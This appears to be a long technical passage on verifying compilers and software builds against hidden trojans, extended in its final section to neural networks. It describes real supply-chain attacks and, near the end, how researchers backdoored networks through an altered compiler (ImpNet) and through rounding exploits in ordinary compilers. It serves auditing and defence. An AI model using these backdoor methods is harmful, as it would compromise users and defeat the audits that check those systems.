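John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. In their experiment, described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), 27 students at two universities wrote Pascal programs from the same specification without communicating. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than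 they would have if their failures were independent. Wheeler suggests this may be because different programmers make mistakes on the same difficult part of a specification.

Wheeler gives two main reasons why this does not undermine DDC. First, Knight and Leveson's students were all trying to write the same program, and some made similar mistakes, whereas DDC looks for a compiler that somebody deliberately wrote to do something different. Two groups are extremely unlikely to write, by accident, the same code for recognising a compiler and copying a trojan into it. Second, the students' programs had to work on a huge range of inputs, but the only inputs that matter in DDC are the source code of the parent and the suspect compiler.

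*RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing low-energy circuits, uses a similar argument to defend its own method. The project has two implementations of the same software and stops work if their outputs differ by even one byte. Shared errors make a majority vote less reliable, but the project treats any disagreement as a warning instead of taking a vote. The paper acknowledges that both implementations could produce the same wrong output, so the project also checks the circuits by simulation.

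DDC has this weakness too. If the trusted compiler and the compilers behind the suspect executable all mistranslate the source code in the same way, the files can match even though the executable does not correspond to the source. Wheeler accepts, based on Knight and Leveson's result, that this is more likely than it would be if compilers failed independently. He still thinks it is rare, because mature compilers pass large collections of tests and regularly compile themselves. He adds that DDC exposed a fault in tcc even though tcc had failed to compile itself correctly. This is weak evidence about shared faults, because GCC translated the same code correctly.

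An attacker who knew of a shared fault could also exploit it by writing compiler source code that looked harmless but that both compilers would turn into something harmful. Neither reading the source code nor DDC would reveal the problem.

The experiment does not measure how often attackers deliberately corrupt two compilers. Wheeler excludes that case by assuming that the auditor has good reason to trust the second compiler. How good that reason is depends on who had access to each compiler and how each was built.

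### A legal kind of proof

Wheeler describes a pass as "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one" when nobody has proved that the trusted compiler and its environment are clean. An auditor usually has only evidence that the premises of Wheeler's formal proofs are true, much as a court has only evidence of what happened. A match is more convincing if the two compilers have no developers, ancestors or machines in common, just as matching testimony is more convincing if the witnesses have never met. Further tests can strengthen the case only if they differ enough from the earlier ones.

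Thompson's moral was about people as well as programs. He warned against code that you did not totally create yourself and added "Especially code from companies that employ people like me", as Cox quotes him in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. DDC reduces how much anyone has to trust the people behind a single compiler, because a false match requires collusion between two groups, an attacker who reaches both, or a shared fault. Someone still has to judge how likely these are.

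Most users will also have to trust whoever runs the check. Wheeler expects few people to do it themselves and proposes that governments or other organisations publish the hashes of compilers that pass. A user who distrusted one organisation could ask another, or repeat the check if the source code was available. Thompson was right that users still have to trust people, but his advice to trust only your own code is much stricter than necessary if other people can check a compiler independently.

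### Compilers written by AI

The shortage of independent compilers may be easing, because AI systems can now write them. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. Simon Willison's weblog note *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) dates the announcement to 5 February 2026. The compiler can build the Linux kernel and passes 99 per cent of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried. He built it to test what the model could do and does not mention DDC.

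Some of its faults would matter little in a trusted compiler. It produces slow programs, but DDC doesn't need fast ones. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, reports that it handles correct C well but is very poor at detecting certain errors. An auditor needs it to translate only one program, which should already be correct. At this price, many organisations could afford the secret compiler that Wheeler recommends. AI could also make it cheaper to rewrite a compiler's source code in another language so that a trojan no longer recognises it. According to Willison's note, Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, thinks AI is taking over this kind of translation.

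Carlini's compiler is less independent than it might seem. It is written in Rust, so its executable depends on rustc, and a trojan in rustc could get into it. It relied on GCC's assembler and linker for the published demonstration, and on GCC itself for one part of the Linux kernel on ordinary PCs. To find faults during development, Carlini also used a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, then checked whether the kernel worked. This would not copy a trojan from GCC into the new compiler's source code, but it would tend to leave undetected any mistake that the two compilers shared.

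Two compilers may also have a common ancestor if the same model wrote both. Carlini calls the compiler Claude wrote a "clean-room implementation" because Claude had no internet access while writing it. A commenter in *building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes*, a discussion on Tildes, objected that the model had already learned from existing code, like engineers who read compiler source code for months before being locked in a room to write their own. Two compilers by the same model might therefore have similar faults, even if neither contains a line copied from the other.

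Other work from 2026 treats AI mainly as a way to make it practical to write extra versions of a program. *Jas* (2026) describes a developer who used AI to write five implementations of a drawing application and compared them to find errors. It cites compilers as the most prominent success of such comparisons. Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, argues that because every version follows the same specification, such projects shift the question of correctness from the code to the specification.

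Two experiments measured how independently AI-written programs fail. Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's study with 23 AI models, which wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

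*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model had written all the programs in a group, the figure fell below 30 per cent.

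Both experiments concern accidental errors in fairly small programs, so they do not show how likely two AI-written compilers are to contain the same trojan. But they give an auditor a reason to use different models if AI writes both compilers. Someone who corrupted a widely used model might also make it add similar trojans to many compilers. Unlike Thompson's, those trojans would at first be in readable source code, but someone would have to find them among perhaps 100,000 lines. Carlini worries about programmers deploying software that they have never personally verified.

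## Reproducible builds, small starting programs and proved compilers

Diverse double-compiling shows whether a compiler's executable corresponds to its source code. Known attackers have mostly tampered elsewhere between the source code and the file that users install. Other defences cover more of the steps in between. Outsiders can repeat a build and compare the results, developers can build a compiler up from a program small enough to check by hand, and mathematicians can prove that a compiler translates programs correctly.

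### Attacks on the way from source code to executable

Induc, the Delphi virus, altered a library rather than the compiler itself. According to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, an infected program looked for Delphi versions 4 to 7 on the machine where it ran. If it found one, it copied the source code of a standard library file, added its own code, compiled the result and put it where Delphi would use it. It then deleted the altered source code. Every program the machine's owner compiled after that contained the virus and could infect the next programmer who ran it. Lipovský (2011), in *Win32/Induc.C*, thought that Thompson's lecture had apparently influenced the design. But Induc spread through finished programs, so it did not need anyone to rebuild Delphi.

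The virus spread for most of a year before Aleksandr Alekseev, a Russian programmer, identified it on 12 August 2009. The antivirus company Sophos then received more than 3,000 different infected programs in about a day, according to Graham Cluley's *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses*. The first version did nothing except spread, so antivirus software had no suspicious behaviour to detect. The messaging program QIP compared itself with a stored checksum each time it started, but the checksum came from an infected build. QIP therefore passed the check while infected and stopped working properly once somebody removed the virus.

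Comparing the library file with a clean copy would have exposed Induc at once. F-Secure's *0wn1ng Delphi* (2009) reported that the virus saved a clean copy on the same disk, under the name `SysConst.bak`.

XcodeGhost also used a file that the build added to every program. Xcode, Apple's development software, was a download of nearly 3 gigabytes, and Apple's servers were slow, so some Chinese developers got it from a local file-sharing service where somebody had put altered copies. *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an extra file of compiled code in these copies. It had the name of a standard Apple component and was in a folder that Xcode searches by default. The attacker had also changed a file that controls the linker, according to Unit 42's *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected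 iOS Apps*. Infected apps, at least two of which passed Apple's review, sent details of the phone to the attacker's servers.

Chinese developers made the discovery public in September 2015. They could already have protected themselves by checking Apple's cryptographic signature on Xcode, which lets anybody confirm that a copy is the one Apple issued. Unit 42 found the extra files when it verified the signature on the altered copies.

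A signature could not protect SolarWinds' customers, because the company itself signed the infected files. SolarWinds makes Orion, a product for managing computer networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a program, also called SUNSPOT, that attackers put on the company's build server. Every second, the program checked whether MsBuild, Microsoft's tool for building software, was running. If MsBuild was building Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a backdoored version, waited for the build to finish, and put the original back. It first checked the original file's hash, probably to avoid breaking the build if the developers had changed the file. The attackers also switched off compiler warnings around the added code.

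The compiler correctly translated the source code it received, so DDC would have found nothing wrong with the compiler, and reviewers who read the source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong there either. Rebuilding Orion on a separate, clean machine would have produced a different executable, but the developers could have treated the difference as a sign of tampering only if two clean builds normally matched bit for bit. The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. SC Media reported that SolarWinds later disclosed two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, appeared to be related to the attack.

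The xz attack of 2024 hid a backdoor in what people took to be the source code. xz is a compression tool, and several Linux distributions load its library into the program that handles remote logins. The project published each release as an archive of source files, and packagers usually built from the archive rather than from the project's public repository. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a line of build instructions that was missing from the repository. The line ran a script that unpacked the rest of the backdoor from files in the repository that were disguised as test data. The script did this only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package on a 64-bit PC running Linux, with GCC and the GNU linker.

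Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, had noticed that failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. People rebuilding the library independently would probably have missed the backdoor, because they would all have started from the same archive and produced the same infected library. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line. But archives often contain generated build files that the repository legitimately lacks, so a reviewer would have had to notice one harmful line among many harmless differences.

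Attackers have used similar methods since. In June 2025 a software developer asked Kaspersky for help with an intruder who turned out to control its build system and code-signing server. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Supply chain attack* (2026) concludes that the defenders apparently stopped the attack before it reached any customers. In March 2026 criminals used credentials they had stolen through a corrupted security scanner to publish backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a program that connects other software to AI models (GitLab, *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents*, 2026). In October 2026 somebody used a developer's account to replace the release executables of a tool from the hosting company OVHcloud (Kovacs, *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, 2026). A rebuild from the tool's source code would not have matched the substituted files.

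The attack on TanStack, a family of web programming libraries, is more instructive because the build records were valid. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA, a project that sets standards for recording how software is made, describes the method in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automatic check ran that code with the project's own privileges. The code left altered files in a cache. When the release process later used the cache, code in the altered files took the process's temporary credentials from memory and published the packages.

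Each package carried a valid signed record that correctly named its repository and release process, but attackers' code had run inside that process. SLSA points out that independent rebuilders would not have shared the poisoned cache, so their results would not have matched the published packages.

None of these attackers planted a self-reproducing trojan in a compiler's executable. Cox remarks in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* that nobody needs Thompson's backdoor when far easier attacks work. This fits the known cases, but a good compiler trojan is also the attack least likely to be discovered.

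### Reproducible builds

A reproducible build produces the same bits whenever the source code, tools and settings are the same. Builds often fail to do this because their output depends on where and when they ran. Cox lists the time, the directory, the user's name and file names among the common causes.

This line of C is enough to spoil a build:

```
printf("Built on %s\n", __DATE__);
```

The compiler replaces `__DATE__` with the current date, so builds on two different days give different executables. The usual remedy is to set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to a fixed time, such as that of the last change to the source code. Tools that support this setting use that time instead of the clock.

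The order of files causes a subtler difference. When a build script packs every file in a folder into one archive, one machine may list the files as `a.o`, `b.o` and another as `b.o`, `a.o`, because file systems need not list them alphabetically. The archives then hold the same files in a different order, so their hashes differ. Sorting the names first solves the problem, provided both machines sort by the same rules. Directory names usually end up in the build output through the information that compilers add for debuggers. Developers can tell the compiler to shorten those names, or run every build in a directory of the same name, as Wheeler did with GCC.

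Once a build is reproducible, outsiders can check the executable that users receive. Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, records the exact version of every tool and library present when each package is built. A rebuilder installs those versions, builds the package from the published source code, and compares a cryptographic hash of the result with the hash of Debian's file. If the hashes match, the build server did not add anything that the rebuilder's machine did not also add. If several organisations rebuild the package on their own machines, an attacker has to corrupt all of those machines, or something they have in common, to avoid detection.

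Independent rebuilders all use the same tools, because a reproducible build requires it. Suppose Debian's copy of GCC contained a trojan that adds a password to the login program. Every honest rebuilder would install that copy of GCC and produce the same login program with the same extra password, so their hashes would agree. Reproducible builds can therefore detect an attack like SUNSPOT but not one like Thompson's. DDC can detect Thompson's attack, but only in compilers whose builds are reproducible.

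Published success rates are high, but they measure different things. Debian's test system builds each package twice, deliberately changing conditions such as the date and directory. Well over 90 per cent of packages in Debian 12, released in 2023, came out the same both times. A match shows that a package can be reproduced, but the test doesn't check the copy users download, so volunteers have since set up public rebuilders that compare their own builds with Debian's released files.

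Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale? Yes*, rebuilt about 710,000 packages from old editions of Nix, a system that records each package's tools and settings precisely. Between 69 and 91 per cent matched the originals, depending on the edition, and the share rose from 2017 to 2023. Build dates accounted for about 15 per cent of the failures. Fedora's developers estimated in 2025 that 90 per cent of their packages were reproducible and set a target of 99 per cent.

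These percentages give every package equal weight, however much a user depends on it. A system with 97 per cent reproducible packages still has a gap if the kernel is in the other 3 per cent. A reproducible package also doesn't protect its users until somebody rebuilds it. In 2023 Cox thought that "approximately no one" checked whether distributed executables matched their source code, even for Linux.

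### Go's chain of compilers

Anyone can build the current Go compiler without running an executable from Google. Go's developers decided that building a version should never require an executable of that same version, so a user can start with a C compiler, build Go 1.4, which is written in C, and then build later versions in turn until they reach the current one.

Cox argues that this leaves no place to hide a backdoor that exists only in an executable. Suppose somebody corrupted the official executable of Go 1.20, which then passed the trojan to every later official release. An auditor who builds the whole chain from Go 1.4 never runs the corrupted file, so her compiler is clean. Because Go's builds are now reproducible, she can also compare her compiler with the official one, and the trojan would cause a mismatch.

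This check is much like DDC, with the C compiler as the trusted compiler and a longer series of compilations. It has the same weakness, because a trojan in the C compiler could recognise the source code of Go 1.4 and add code that survives every later step. However, the trojan would have to recognise many versions of a compiler that changed greatly over the years.

Go's developers have published programs that repeat the official builds. They used these programs to verify a version of Go that came with Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, without running Ubuntu. The chain of builds protects only people who rely on somebody having built it from the beginning. A programmer who builds the newest Go with last year's official executable has checked only one step in that chain.

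### Starting from a few hundred bytes

The C compiler at the start of Go's chain was itself built using a long series of earlier compilers. A group of volunteers has tried to remove that dependence by building a C compiler up from a very small program. This starting program, or seed, is hex0, from the stage0 project.

hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips comments, and writes each pair as one byte. Its input looks like this:

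```
B8 04000000   # put the number 4 in register eax
CD 80         # call the operating system
```

From these lines, hex0 writes the seven bytes B8, 04, 00, 00, 00, CD and 80. A reader with the processor's manual can confirm that B8 means "put the following number in register eax" and can see that the executable contains the same digits as the text.

The source code of hex0 is a text of this kind. The version for ordinary PCs that the Linux distribution Guix adopted in 2023 is 357 bytes long in its finished form, so a reviewer has 714 hexadecimal digits to check. Thompson's trojan added 2,194 bytes to his compiler, about six times the size of the finished hex0 program.

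Each program in the chain then makes it possible to write the next one in a more convenient language:

| Program | Language of its source code | What it can translate |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Hexadecimal digits | Hexadecimal digits |
| hex1 | Hexadecimal digits | Digits with one-letter labels for places in the program |
| hex2 | The language of hex1 | Digits with longer labels |
| M0 | The language of hex2 | Instructions with names instead of numbers |
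| A first C compiler | The language of M0 | A small part of C |
| M2-Planet | That small part of C | A larger part of C |
| GNU Mes | Simple C, and Scheme | Enough C to compile tcc |
| tcc | C | Nearly all of C |
| GCC 2.95, then later versions | C, and eventually C++ | C and C++ |

In hex0, an instruction that jumps to another part of the program has to contain the distance in bytes, and the programmer has to recalculate it after every change. hex1 calculates the distance from a label. GNU Mes is the largest step, since it contains a Scheme interpreter and a C compiler that runs on it. That compiler is slow, but it only has to compile a modified copy of tcc. The old GCC comes next because its source code is simpler than a modern version's.

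*The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Nieuwenhuizen and Courtès, 2023) announced that Guix built its standard tools in this way. Guix had previously relied on many megabytes of ready-made executables of GCC and other tools.

The chain depends on some executables that it does not build. The seed needs an operating system to load it and handle its files, normally a copy of Linux built by some other compiler. Guix also uses a ready-made copy of Guile, a Scheme interpreter, to start each build and set up its files, and this copy is thousands of times larger than the seed. A corrupted kernel or Guile could alter any program in the table. A related project, live-bootstrap, goes further by starting some builds with a tiny kernel written in hexadecimal digits, but it still depends on the processor and its built-in software.

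Even with a short seed, there is still a lot of source code to audit. An auditor can read hex0 in an afternoon and the first few programs in perhaps a few weeks, but the old versions of GCC contain far more code than one person can carefully review. If an attacker had put a trojan in the source code of any compiler on the list, the chain would build it and pass it on. Many source archives also contain build scripts that a program generated and nobody reads, and the extra line in xz was in one of those. live-bootstrap therefore deletes generated files and regenerates them.

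The chain is most useful together with DDC. An auditor who doubts her copy of GCC needs a trusted compiler with a different ancestry, and a compiler descended from 714 readable digits is an excellent candidate. The Marrakesh comparison of GNU Mes builds used existing copies of GCC to check Mes, but the chain can also be used to check GCC.

### Compilers with a proof

Rebuilding and bootstrapping show where an executable came from, but not that the compiler translates correctly. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that its translation is correct, and a computer program has checked every step of the proof. Leroy (2009) describes CompCert in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*.

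Let $S$ be a C program and $\text{comp}(S)$ the result of compiling it, which is either an error message or a program $C$ in assembly language. Let $\text{Beh}(P)$ be the set of behaviours that a program $P$ may show. A behaviour is the sequence of inputs and outputs together with whether the program finishes. The main theorem is, in simplified form,

$$\text{comp}(S) = C \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \text{Beh}(C) \subseteq \text{Beh}(S),$$

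for every $S$ that never does anything the C language leaves undefined, such as reading beyond the end of an array.

The theorem states a subset relation rather than equality because C sometimes permits several behaviours for the same program. For example, C does not specify which function runs first in `f() + g()`. If `f` prints "a" and `g` prints "b", the program may print "ab" or "ba". The compiler has to choose one, and the theorem guarantees only that the compiled program does something the source code allows.

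CompCert's theorem rules out the login backdoor. A login program that accepts `codenih` shows a behaviour that its source code does not allow, so the function $\text{comp}$ cannot produce one. The theorem also rules out additions that DDC would accept. Wheeler mentions that in 2016 programmers found that Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting calls into compiled programs to report on the programs' use. If the compiler's source code specified those calls, its executable would match the source and pass DDC. But a call that sends data is an output, and a compiler that satisfied the theorem could not add one.

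Tests support CompCert's proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) fed random programs to eleven compilers and reported more than 325 faults. In about six years of processor time on CompCert, they found no wrong translation in the parts the proof covered. They did find faults in parts it did not then cover, including the first stage, which reads the C text. Leroy's colleagues have since extended the proof to some of that stage.

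The theorem is about the mathematical function $\text{comp}$, whereas users run an executable. CompCert's developers wrote the function in the language of a proof assistant, Coq, now called Rocq. One tool translates the function into the programming language OCaml, and an OCaml compiler turns that into the executable. A trojan in the OCaml compiler could recognise CompCert and corrupt it without affecting the proof. Goerigk demonstrated that a compiler can be correct in its source code while its executable is corrupted. OCaml's compiler is self-hosting and its source archive includes a ready-made copy of itself, so such an attack is plausible. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer applied DDC to that copy in OCaml 4.07 and reported in 2022 that it passed. CompCert's output also goes through an ordinary assembler and linker.

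### Carrying the proof to the executable

CakeML closes most of this gap. It is a compiler for a language in the ML family, which includes OCaml, and its developers proved it correct in the HOL4 proof assistant. Kumar, Myreen, Norrish and Owens describe in *CakeML* (2014) how they extended the proof to the compiler's own machine code.

They began with the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4, which we can again call $\text{comp}$. A tool then produced a CakeML program, $p$, together with a proof that $p$ computes $\text{comp}$. Next they worked out $\text{comp}(p)$ inside HOL4, by logical steps, in the way that one might prove $2 + 2 = 4$. The result was a theorem of the form

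$$\text{comp}(p) = m,$$

where $m$ is a particular list of bytes. The correctness theorem covers every program that $\text{comp}$ translates, including $p$, so $m$ behaves as $p$ specifies. And since $p$ computes $\text{comp}$, running the bytes $m$ computes $\text{comp}$ too.

In Wheeler's terms, this proves that the compiler's executable corresponds to its source code. No earlier compiler translated $p$, so none could have inserted a trojan. Any compiler that reproduces itself passes the bootstrap test, even a corrupted one, but the correctness theorem could not hold for a corrupted compiler.

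The theorem depends on a mathematical description of the processor, which a real chip may not match. It also doesn't cover the small amount of C code that lets CakeML programs read and write files, which an ordinary C compiler has to translate. Beyond that, the guarantee depends mostly on HOL4 accepting only valid proofs.

HOL4 limits the damage its own faults can do. Only a small core can create theorems, and only by applying a fixed set of simple logical rules. The much larger part that searches for proofs must use the core for each step, so a mistake there may prevent a proof but cannot create a false theorem. Rocq has a larger core, which checks finished proofs. Sozeau and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Coq Coq Correct!* that developers had found about one critical fault a year in Coq. Such a fault may let somebody prove a false statement, but CompCert's proof doesn't necessarily use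 it.

The core of a proof assistant is also a compiled program. HOL4 normally runs on the ML system Poly/ML, and a trojan there could in principle make HOL4 display a theorem it had never proved, or save different bytes from the ones in the theorem. The attacker would have to recognise one calculation within an enormous proof. An auditor could respond as she would with a compiler, by checking the proof with a second proof assistant on a different ML system. Researchers have also used CakeML to build a proof assistant, Candle, and proved its core correct. They had to carry out that proof in HOL4, and because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they had to assume a stronger logic than the one they were checking.

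### What each method leaves to be trusted

| Method | What it establishes | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | The released executable comes from the published source code and the stated tools | The compiler and other tools that all rebuilders share |
| Seed bootstrapping | The compiler has no large ready-made compiler among its ancestors | The kernel, the program that runs the builds, and the source code of every compiler in the chain |
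| CompCert | The method of translation is correct | Rocq, the OCaml compiler, the assembler and linker, and the definition of C |
| CakeML | The compiler's own machine code is correct | HOL4 and the system it runs on, the description of the processor, and some C code |

All four also need working hardware, and someone has to read the source code of the program that the compiler translates.

For most software, reproducible builds give the most protection for the effort, because they address the attacks that people have actually carried out. A proved compiler on SolarWinds' server would have made no difference, since SUNSPOT changed the source code before any compiler read it. Reproducible builds also take less work. Removing a build date may take an afternoon, while CompCert and CakeML each took specialists years and cover one language or part of one. CompCert also produces slower programs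 than GCC at its highest optimization settings, so few projects outside fields such as aviation and nuclear power have a reason to switch.

A compiler trojan reverses this order. People who rebuild a program with the same corrupted compiler will keep getting matching results, but an auditor with a compiler built from the hex0 chain could detect the corruption by DDC.

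## Applying the compiler checks to neural networks

DDC gives an auditor grounds for believing that an executable does what its source code specifies. To apply the same reasoning to a neural network, the auditor would need an equivalent of the source code. The best candidate is everything people prepare before training, namely the training data, the training program and its settings. Training then corresponds to compilation, and the weights correspond to the executable.

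| Compiler case | Neural network | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, training program and settings | The data give examples of behaviour and leave the rest open |
| Compiler | Training | Tiny rounding differences can lead to different weights |
| Executable | Weights | No text specifies what the weights ought to do |
| Old compiler builds the new one | Old model produces training data for the new one | The old model influences the new one but does not translate it |

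### What training data leave open

Suppose somebody trains a network on three examples, in which the right output for 0 is 0, for 1 is 1 and for 2 is 2. The rule $y = x$ fits all three. So does

$$y = x + x(x-1)(x-2),$$

because the extra term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. For the input 3, however, the short rule gives 3 and the long one gives 9. A network that has learned the long rule hasn't mistranslated anything, because the examples do not specify an output for 3. Real training sets are far larger, but they too cover only a small part of what users may type.

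Correspondence between a network and its training data has no clear meaning. A login program that accepts `codenih` departs from its source code even if nobody ever types that password, because the source code specifies what should happen for every password. Training data specify outputs only for the examples they contain, so a network with a backdoor can match every example and misbehave only on other inputs.

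The backdoor may also come from the training data. If an attacker adds examples that teach the network to respond to a trigger, even a training process that nobody has tampered with will reproduce that behaviour, just as an unmodified compiler passed on the hidden account in InterBase. Reading the source code exposed that account, but reading helps less with training data, which may run to billions of words and in which harmful examples do not have to look harmful.

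The training program specifies a procedure, so an auditor can ask whether particular weights came from running that procedure on particular data. She would learn from the answer where the network came from, but not whether it is harmless.

### Corrupted compilers for networks

Developers also often compile trained networks in the ordinary sense, using a deep-learning compiler such as TVM to turn them into fast code for a phone or a graphics processor (GPU). This step has a specification, because the trained network defines the calculation that the compiled code should perform.

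In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered the compiler TVM to add a backdoor to the networks it compiled. One of these networks detected harmful text, and a user could make it accept a threatening message by placing the word "and" at certain distances in the message. The trigger used seven distances, each of up to nine words or word fragments, giving $9^7$, or about 4.8 million, combinations. A search of Wikipedia found no text that would trigger the backdoor by accident. For image recognition, the trigger was a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with barely visible changes in colour. It involved 300 yes-or-no choices, far too many to find by guessing. The backdoor worked every time and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

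No audit of the training data or the weights would reveal this backdoor, because it is in neither. Clifford and colleagues decompiled one of the infected networks and found about 600 extra lines of code in a function of about 12,000 lines. They think an auditor who already knew how the attack worked could find such code, but that it could not be found in general.

The attack resembles the login backdoor in Thompson's lecture, which Clifford and colleagues cite, but has no equivalent of his second trigger. TVM compiles networks, not itself, so the hidden code cannot copy itself into the next version of TVM. The checks for ordinary software also apply to network compilers such as TVM, which is an ordinary program with public source code. An auditor can read that code, build TVM from it, and apply DDC to the C++ compiler she builds it with.

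Clifford and colleagues also considered compiling each layer of a network with a different compiler, but advised against it. Every additional compiler gives an attacker another target, and corrupting the one that compiles the first layer could be enough to compromise the whole network. Using a different compiler helps in DDC because the auditor uses it only as a check, whereas here every compiler would contribute code to the finished network.

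### Honest compilers and rounding

Even an unaltered compiler makes comparison difficult, because computers round the results of arithmetic. In the common 64-bit format, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. Deep-learning compilers rearrange calculations to save time, so a compiled network usually gives slightly different numbers from the original.

Different compilers translate the same program differently. DDC gets around this by compiling twice, which only works if the program under test is itself a compiler. A network that recognises photographs outputs only a score for each possible label, so an auditor would have to compare the scores from two compiled versions, and those scores differ even when neither compiler has a backdoor.

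Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compared the scores from three image-recognition networks before and after compilation with three compilers, using 100 images for each. Every compiled network changed some scores, all by less than a millionth, but the label with the highest score never changed. A tester who required identical scores would have rejected all three compilers. Allowing differences of up to a millionth would let all three pass, but an attacker can exploit differences that small.

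In the attack that Chen and colleagues designed, the attacker publishes a network that is harmless until a user compiles it with an ordinary, unaltered compiler. Suppose, to simplify, that when an image contains the trigger, an early part of the network calculates 0.5000001 before compilation and 0.5000004 afterwards. The attacker has the network subtract 0.5000002 and then replace any negative result with zero, a step that many networks contain anyway. The original network gets 0 and the compiled version gets 0.0000002. The attacker trains the rest of the network to output his chosen label whenever this result is above zero. A tester who compared the early part's output in the two versions would see a difference well within her tolerance.

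Chen and colleagues tested this attack on six networks. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors gave similar results for these networks and clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked on at least 96 per cent of images and usually on all of them. The original and compiled versions gave the same predictions for at least 99.9 per cent of ordinary images.

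DDC would find nothing wrong with these compilers, because they contain no backdoor. Trying a second compiler does not reliably help either, because some of the networks also became backdoored under compilers that the attack was not designed for. Another network's backdoor worked 99.8 per cent of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but no more often than chance in the five other settings. A second compiler would have produced a harmless version of that network, but an auditor comparing the two versions would notice a difference only if one of her test images contained the trigger.

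Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded networks on the website Hugging Face and found "natural triggers" in 31. They searched for inputs that gave two labels almost equal scores, so that rounding during compilation could decide between them. Nobody planted these triggers, so they are closer to ordinary rounding faults than to backdoors. Still, they show that a network can give the same labels before and after compilation on a sample of inputs but different labels on others.

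### Repeating the training

An auditor could check whether weights came from particular data by repeating the training and comparing the results. But training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so an early rounding difference affects every later step.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that repeated training runs matched exactly on one type of GPU with the same software, data order and random seed, but that the weights drifted apart on different types. GPU types divide large sums among their processing units differently, so they add the numbers in different orders. Delays in fetching numbers from memory can also change the order.

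The trainer and the auditor can remove most of the differences between their GPUs' results by calculating with more digits than the final weights need and rounding after each operation. Two values near a rounding boundary can still fall on opposite sides of it. If one GPU calculates 0.1499 and another calculates 0.1501, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.1 and 0.2. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies the trainer's choice in such cases. With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights when training an image network with 23 million weights and when further training GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, on Shakespeare. The auditor had to copy only about 20 to 25 roundings in each training step.

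Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storage was a bigger problem. The image network is tiny by current standards, but its compressed log took up about 91 megabytes per step, so a full run of about 78,000 steps would need about 7 terabytes.

If the two results differ, the trainer and auditor can find where their runs diverged. Each saves a hash of the weights at regular intervals during training. They compare the hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of the half in which the disagreement began, and keep halving until one interval remains. With 1,000 saved hashes, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only that interval to see who was wrong.

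A dishonest trainer might falsify the log to steer the auditor towards a network the trainer has chosen. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the auditor copies too few roundings for anyone to plant a chosen backdoor this way, but they leave a full analysis to future work. Their three GPUs were also similar, all made by NVIDIA and running PyTorch. This is a weakness for the same reason that checking GNU Mes with three versions of GCC was.

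Repeating a whole training run also takes at least as much computing as the original. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. They propose tests that need less computing, for which the developer hands over the data, the training program and copies of the weights saved during training.

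For a while after training on an example, a network predicts it better than similar examples that it never trained on. In the main test, the auditor checks whether each saved copy of the weights shows this effect for the examples that the developer says came just before it. Checking 1 per cent of the examples adds about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training. To stop a developer from inventing a training history afterwards, the training program has to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data, so that changing one example changes both. The auditor can also repeat short stretches of training that look suspicious.

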